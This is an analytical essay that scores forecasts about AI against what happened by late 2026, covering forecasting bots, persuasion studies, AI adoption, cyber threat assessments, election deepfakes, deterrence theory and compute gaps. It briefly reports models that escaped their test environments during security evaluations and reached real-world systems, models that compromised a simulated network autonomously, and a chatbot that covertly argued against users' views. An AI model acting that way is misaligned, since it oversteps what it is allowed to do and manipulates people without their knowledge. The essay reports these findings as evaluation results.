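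Releasing a product doesn't mean people will use it. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The last stage, when organisations, laws and working habits adapt, is the slowest and least predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification for this stage. Older factories drove all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor changed nothing else. Owners also had to redesign the building, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms had to find it by experiment.

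The comparison with electricity is weaker for the early stages of diffusion than for the later ones. Electrification required power stations and wiring, while a new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because waiting for equipment was never the main delay. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

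### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the quantity that matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They doubt that anybody can measure intelligence on a single scale, although many people who expect superintelligence picture one that runs from animals through humans to future AIs far beyond. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. They therefore compare an AI acting alone with people working with AI.

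Chess is a difficult case for this argument, since a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept the program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the computer's speed and expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. In many other tasks, they think people are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that is due to chance and that no skill could remove. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives the example of the weather, where chaos theory rules out a precise forecast for a day one year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster.

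"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good as possible at forecasting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that they had never thought biology set the limit. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and AI may too. This makes the prediction more sensible but harder to test, because any improvement humans get from AI counts as human performance. If the humans can use the best bots, the prediction fails only when human judgment adds nothing, as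 in chess.

### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of its professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the following months, according to Metaculus. Metaculus scores the ten best bots as a team against the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The earlier figures below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

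| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season.

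A pool of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the top ten, losing to the professionals by 12.08 points a question. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the team of ten. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, a large pool should have cancelled most of them, so the bots were probably making many of the same mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, when the bots were losing by almost 20 points. The gap nearly disappeared within a year, much faster than their essay would lead a reader to expect. Their prediction that AI would not clearly pull ahead still holds. The change from spring to summer was too small to show whether the bots are levelling off or about to take the lead.

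Results elsewhere are similar but less reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Some ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, where a system can do well by copying the price. *The copier line*, an analysis on a forecasting forum, found that 442 of the 527 entrants scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly argues that nobody has explored whether the leading systems forecast independently. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but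 the forum analysis suggests that the concern is real.

In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. In August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were now close.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander considers forecasting a great test of the whole theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, and he expects a decisive answer within two years. If bots match the best human forecasters and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about other skills. If the bots keep improving at their recent rate, they should be well ahead of the best humans by mid-2027.

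The blogger behind AGI Friday disagrees about what the test would prove. He and several colleagues compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and box-office revenue, and found that the markets were only slightly better. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he concludes that there is a low limit on how well anyone can forecast, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about forecasting and still wrong about most other tasks.

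This is a strong objection. Narayanan and Kapoor use forecasting as an example of a general rule, but chance plays an unusually large part in forecasting. Success there would be weak evidence about engineering or mathematics, where there is usually a better answer to find.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a more informative test, because there is no obvious reason why human performance should be close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised earlier experiments in which people lost nothing by being persuaded, or lost only a £20 bonus that went to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous.

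Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026).

This result doesn't strictly refute the prediction, since giving to charity is hardly against a donor's interests in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant, but it counts against their reason for it. They expected trained humans to be close to the best possible performance, and professional canvassers have plenty of training and practice. If an AI can raise nearly three times as much, the canvassers were far from that limit.

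Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their forecast by saying it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as a persuader's limited patience. If AI does better mainly because it never tires of a conversation, they could call that a minor advantage and keep their forecast. But for anyone worried about manipulation, a tireless persuader is a large part of the problem.

A second experiment fits their wider theory better. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. AI can evidently change people's minds when they discuss a subject with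 it directly, but ordinary use gives it much less opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise distinguish what a system can do in a test from what happens once people use it.

The two experiments suggest that the essay underestimated AI's ability to persuade but was more accurate about the effects of that ability. Both measured opinions or donations, so they don't show whether AI could persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

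### How far use has spread

By late 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use was rising gradually. In a third-quarter Gallup survey, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

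These figures fit a slow diffusion process well, and they are consistent with productivity statistics that have barely moved. In a November 2026 talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel said that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

However, a survey that asks only whether AI affected profit cannot detect growth in that effect at firms that already report one. A Census figure showing that one quarter of businesses use AI counts a bank that runs thousands of AI agents the same as a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that some of their customers use AI intensively.

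Slow adoption so far also does little to show whether Narayanan and Kapoor or their main rivals are right. In the AI 2027 scenario, the critical changes happen inside a few AI companies before most of the economy has adapted. Its forecasters could therefore accept the results of all three surveys without changing their predicted dates.

Narayanan and his colleagues have tried to find out what is holding firms back from adopting AI. Businesses most often cite reliability, so his team separated it from capability. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so somebody would have to check everything. Benchmarks usually report the same score in both cases.

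The team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, the agent's ability to judge its own work, and how much damage its failures caused. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This is a good explanation for slow adoption, and a better one than managers' stubbornness. Critics can watch for a sudden rise in reliability, which would remove one of the main obstacles to adoption.

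### Software and mathematics

The same Census figures show that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Narayanan agrees that programmers have adopted AI agents unusually quickly, and treats software as an early sign of what will happen elsewhere.

Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can maintain and take responsibility for. AI speeds up the coding, which was only about a third of the work to start with. By the weak-link arithmetic, an agent that did the coding instantly would multiply an engineer's output by at most 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. He thinks the other two parts may be growing.

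METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and credited AI with most of the increase. This doesn't rule out Narayanan's account, because research progress differs from an engineer's output and the low end of METR's range is below 1.5. But if the central estimate is right, AI is probably speeding up more than just coding.

Narayanan's case on jobs is stronger, but the evidence is more mixed than he suggests. He points out that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be practically extinct in five years. He also says that employment of translators has stayed more or less stable, although machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. But his 2025 essay with Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial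 job losses.

The barriers to using AI are even weaker in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, a wrong proof harms nobody, and mathematicians need no licence to publish. AI went from solving competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis in a couple of years, while approvals and liability rules were still slowing its use in medicine.

The nearby field of theoretical computer science shows how quickly institutions can come under pressure. STOC, one of its leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. For 2027, its organisers limited each author to five papers, made submissions and authors' names public, and required a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding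 them. Even with these rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as before.

Factories had to reorganise before they could benefit from electricity. Here the order was roughly reversed, because researchers used AI first and the conference had to reorganise afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that producing many papers is not the same as advancing knowledge, and that checking and understanding them is now the bottleneck. That would be a reasonable defence for many of the papers, but not for the proofs that settled famous problems.

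### The missing speed of progress

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change readers' view of the thesis. This follows from their theory, in which the limits lie outside the AI. It also gives them little reason to follow capabilities closely, and their remarks about capabilities have proved less accurate than those about adoption.

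In the same article, they wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 talk, Narayanan took the possibility seriously enough to ask what would follow if a company achieved it within a year. He also said that language models seemed nowhere near the great "eureka moments" of science, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to call a narrow problem, though how much creativity the proof required is debatable.

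These were passing comments without dates or probabilities, so they can't be scored like Todd's benchmark forecasts. But together with the forecasting bots and the donation experiment, they all err in the same direction because they rest on the assumption that capability matters little to the outcome. This pattern is a blind spot, even though the forecast of slow diffusion has done well.

Narayanan has since made the forecast more conditional. In his keynote, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Even then, he doesn't expect everyone to lose their jobs, because companies would still need clinical trials, new regulations and reliable products. He expects AI to become economically transformative over a couple of decades, without further improvement in the models. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes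 in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he said AI would eventually do any task that people can specify precisely, while people would keep the work that nobody has defined yet.

The exception covers the event whose date the AI Futures Project is trying to predict. That group's forecast now assumes that governments won't slow AI down. Each side's model leaves out the other's main subject, so a reader can't simply average the two forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge something similar when they write that, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

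The theory in "AI as Normal Technology" could have been used to predict more about where AI would move quickly. The paper explains in detail why AI moves slowly in some fields: mistakes are costly, knowledge is unwritten, experiments involve people, or a regulator has to approve the product. Roughly the opposite is true of software and mathematics. But the paper, published in 2025, said that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared to be modest, and it didn't say which other fields might lack these obstacles.

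Criminals and hostile states don't need a regulator's approval to use AI in an attack, and they can tolerate a tool that usually fails if it sometimes works. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and they left military AI out of their analysis.

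## Security studies: threat assessments, deterrence theory and the chip gap

Security analysts study hostile governments, criminals and others whom *AI as Normal Technology* mostly leaves out. They overstated the threat AI posed to the 2024 elections and, in their early estimates, underestimated its hacking ability. Their theories of rivalry between the United States and China are much harder to check.

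### How analysts judge a threat

A threat assessment combines capability and intent. A neighbour with a large army but no hostile intent poses little threat, as does a hostile neighbour with no army. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, applied this scheme to AI in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report divides attackers into highly capable states, a middle tier that includes organised crime, and novices. It rates each group's intent and skill, then estimates how much AI will help it with five activities, such as choosing targets and stealing data.

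Analysts have few past cases of AI as a weapon, so they compare it to other technologies, especially nuclear weapons. The comparison suggests that a few states will lead, that governments can control the key materials, and that fear of retaliation will keep rivals in check. But anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it, which makes it harder for governments to track than warheads or uranium.

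Security analysts also plan for the worst case, because missing an attack usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. If it does ten times as much harm, an analyst should warn whenever the chance of an attack is above about 9%, and ten out of eleven warnings at that threshold will be wrong. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. Planning for the worst case makes sense when deciding what to defend, but it produces bad forecasts when readers take "possible" to mean "probable".

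British intelligence analysts do attach probabilities to their judgements, using a fixed list of terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

This makes the NCSC's forecasts easier to score than most warnings about AI.

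### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said AI was amplifying it. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in academia, business, government and civil society, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Extreme weather came second.

The respondents judged how severe each risk would be over two years. A ranking by severity includes no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Its misinformation category also covers every kind of misinformation, with or without AI. A count of deepfakes therefore tests a narrower claim than the one the Forum made, though many headlines reported the narrower one.

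Before the British general election in July 2024, security researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, warned that deepfakes could be used to fake political endorsements or confuse voters. They urged regulators to act, as The Independent's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says* reports. According to King's College London, they had found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, but little evidence that it had stopped any candidate from winning. Some of the 112 elections had not yet taken place, so the final share could rise but not fall.

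The Alan Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and found no meaningful effect on the British, French or European Parliament results, according to IET (2024), the engineers' professional body. The institute found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the American presidential campaign, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In January 2025 Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024. AI content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it.

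In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database compiled by WIRED. Thirty-nine involved no attempt to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version to speak to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that similar content could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars each. In one collection of American election misinformation, crude edits such as slowed-down video were seven times as common as AI content.

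The WIRED database probably missed some cases, since a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries and researchers can't see most private messages. The comparison with crude edits still holds unless the missing cases are overwhelmingly AI-made. Researchers also can't rerun an election without the deepfakes to measure their effect.

The warnings treated the cost of making a convincing fake as the main obstacle to deceiving voters. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution and demand matter more, because people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, and a badly made fake works nearly as well on them. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. Journalists and fact-checkers had not expected this.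 On this account, analysts were right about what the technology could do but assumed that people would use it mainly to deceive.

Similar alarms had accompanied OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023, and had preceded the 2020 American election. The error is a blind spot because it repeats in the same direction and has an identifiable cause.

The analysts gave less attention to several harms that did occur. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, and a real parliamentary candidate who received abuse after people wrongly decided that he was an AI invention. Alarm about deepfakes may have helped spread that rumour. By 2025 the Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, was studying financial scams, attempts to keep voters at home and efforts to plant false information in chatbots. The persuasion experiments of 2026 suggest that chatbots could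 also sway voters by arguing with them openly, without any faked video.

### The cyber assessments, claim by claim

The NCSC's first assessment covered the two years to early 2026 and explicitly assumed no breakthrough towards transformative AI. Its successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared in May 2025.

| NCSC claim | Term used | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
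| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Unclear for those two years; a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 |
| 2024: attackers will improve existing methods | None | Correct, and still true in November 2026 |
| 2024: sophisticated uses will stay with skilled, well-funded groups | Highly likely | Probably correct to 2025, less so since |
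| 2025: finding and exploiting software flaws will be AI's most important use | Highly likely | Well supported |
| 2025: more states and criminals will gain access to AI tools | Highly likely | Correct |
| 2025: only highly capable states will harness AI's full potential in the near term | None | Doubtful |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | AI has done this in simulation |

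The NCSC was mostly right about direction. Software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC officials also said in November that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, but that AI had made them faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. They attributed the rise in AI-driven attacks partly to cheap, capable open models (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

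Many of these claims, however, were unlikely to be wrong. Five of the six key judgements of May 2025 use the words "almost certainly", usually to say that something will increase, without giving a figure. The claim about fully automated attacks carried a real risk of being wrong, and the NCSC put it in the body of the assessment.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.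 The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

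The NCSC's Brier score depends on what counts as a fully automated advanced attack. If the attack on the simulated network counts, a forecast of 30%, the middle of the "unlikely" range, scores 0.49, about twice as bad as a forecast of 50%. If only an attack on a defended, real organisation counts, the forecast is open until 2027 and would score 0.09 if no such attack happened by then. At 30%, neither outcome would be very surprising, and the NCSC had also written that "technical surprise is likely".

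The NCSC's model of the problem is stronger evidence of a blind spot. Its table of attackers gives novices the largest gain from simple uses such as phishing, but the NCSC tied sophisticated uses to an attacker's own expertise, data and money, so states would gain the most from them. In 2024 it expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network after breaking in, and novices none. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI finds that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Companies make those improvements for ordinary commercial reasons. If the model supplies the expertise, access to the model matters most, and the developer has a large say in who gets it. OpenAI, for example, offers the version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions on hacking only to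 approved security users.

States are still the most persistent attackers, although they did not produce the largest change in capability. The NCSC's chief executive attributes 75% of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

The table also has no row for an incident without an attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. Nobody intended to harm those systems, so an analyst looking for capable and hostile people would not have found any.

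AISI employs specialists who measure AI directly, but it also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models soon exceeded that trend too. The first rate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second 5.9-fold. Trend extrapolators made the same error, so combining them with security analysts on one panel would not have corrected it.

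### Deterrence borrowed from nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper starts from mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

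Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their model, a state close to building superintelligence might come to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Every government can foresee this, so none tries to race ahead. They think this already describes the position of the great powers. They also opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which they expected China to notice and resist.

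Whether a rival would really attack comes down to a comparison:

q × s × D > E

Here q is the chance that the project would otherwise succeed, s is the chance that sabotage stops it, D is the damage the rival expects from its success, and E is the rival's expected loss from the sabotage, including the risk of war. If a government gives the project a 5% chance and thinks sabotage would work half the time, D has to be 40 times as large as E. At a 50% chance of success, it has to be only four times as large. The theory therefore depends heavily on whether political leaders believe superintelligence is near, which is a question about AI forecasts rather than weapons.

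Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against an unfinished project, without a clear sign that the project has crossed a line. Sabotage might only delay the project, especially if the work is spread over many sites. An attack on the territory of a nuclear power could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. In terms of the comparison above, RAND argues that s is lower and E higher than the theory needs.

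There is no public evidence that any government sabotaged a leading AI project in 2026 to keep it from reaching superintelligence. This doesn't help much in choosing between the two views. The RAND analysts would expect no sabotage because they consider the threat weak, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could say either that the threat is working or that nobody is close enough to superintelligence yet. Successful covert sabotage would also look like an ordinary technical failure.

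The year's visible politics did not look much like a contest between two governments. Leaders of American AI companies publicly supported slowing down, and in September subscribers sued four of the companies, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to hold safety talks. The White House relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Chinese companies kept publishing powerful models for anyone to download, which a government secretly racing for dominance would be unlikely to allow,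 and China had not merged its laboratories, as AI 2027 had forecast it would.

A theory that includes only states cannot account for a company that wants to slow down but fears a lawsuit. Governments could still take over if AI became obviously decisive, and the theory might then fit better. But in 2026 it left out the organisations making most of the decisions.

### Seven per cent of the computing capacity

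Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments guard advanced AI chips as they guard enriched uranium. Analysts of state rivalry often use chips to judge who is ahead, because they can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and track chip exports through trade records. The quality of a country's algorithms is much harder to judge from outside.

By this measure China is far behind. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

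The gap between models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

By a rough calculation, a forecast based on hardware alone would overstate China's lag. Seven per cent is a 14-fold gap. Epoch AI's figures imply that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so the leader had a fourteenth of its present effective compute a little over a year ago. A forecaster who assumed equally good algorithms and treated the two sites as typical would therefore expect China to be a little over a year behind, or further behind if its algorithms were worse. The measured gap is about a quarter of the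 gap expected with equal algorithms.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese companies don't train only at that site, and they can rent computers abroad or learn from the outputs of American models. Benchmark scores may also overstate the ability of models tuned to do well on them. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is larger than three months. Epoch AI put the lag of open models on cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

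Even so, a country with 14 times the chip capacity can run many more copies of a model, serve more users and try more experiments, which could matter enormously once AI does most AI research. The mistake is to use the number of chips as a measure of how good the best model is, because methods spread between companies much faster than factories can be built.

### When a warning prevents the event

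Security analysts publish warnings so that somebody will act, so when a predicted threat doesn't appear, they can argue, as most forecasters can't, that the warning worked. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Far fewer did, but by then governments had negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Nobody knows exactly how much of the difference was due to the treaty.

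The claim that a warning prevented the danger it predicted can still be partly tested. If the warning worked, somebody must have taken a protective step before the danger was due, and the danger should be greater where nobody took that step. Attempts to cause harm should also continue, but fewer should succeed, unless the step discouraged people from trying.

The evidence mostly suggests that prevention was not why the elections escaped the predicted flood of political misinformation. Meta's LLaMA model was available without effective controls from 2023, and the crude edits, which nobody had stopped, served many of the purposes people had expected deepfakes to serve. But the law probably had some effect. A robocall in January 2024 imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote. The consultant who arranged it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact noted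 that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it. *Generative Propaganda* also found that creators avoided deception because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

Prevention is more plausible in cybersecurity. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The fixes may have prevented one, or attackers may have been slower to adopt the tools. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks since September, which favours the second explanation, though the rise might have been larger without the fixes.

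The NCSC's latest forecasts will be a better test. The agency considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will search for weaknesses across the economy and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. If no such attack happens, the NCSC will be able to credit this spending. Outsiders could check that claim by comparing attempted attacks with successful ones, since current AI-driven attacks are noisy and easy to detect.

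The NCSC could make the check stricter by stating two probabilities in advance, one if defences improve as planned and one if they do not. It came close in May 2025, when it said there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". It did not say how likely a lag was, or how likely the increased vulnerability would be without one.

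## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biological threats to forecast the same questions and try to persuade one another. The main questions were about whether these dangers would kill much or all of humanity by 2100, and those forecasts can't be scored yet. The tournament also included dozens of shorter-run questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025.

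### How the tournament worked

According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online teams and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, participants saw the forecasts and arguments of the other merged teams and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Clancy counts 59 questions and the Institute 172, probably because many questions asked about several dates, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

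The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. A prize for accuracy about 2100 would come too late to motivate anybody, so they also rewarded people for writing persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. They hoped that participants would have to understand the other side's arguments to predict its forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. At the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that experts gave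 a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI and superforecasters 0.38%, although both groups thought AI should be a priority for extra resources.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on clean energy

The AI rows below give the probability each group assigned to the actual result. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

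| | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | Occurred |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | Occurred |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | Occurred |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Occurred |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram | $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 a kilogram |
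| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. The experts did clearly better, but they gave none of the four even a 50% chance.

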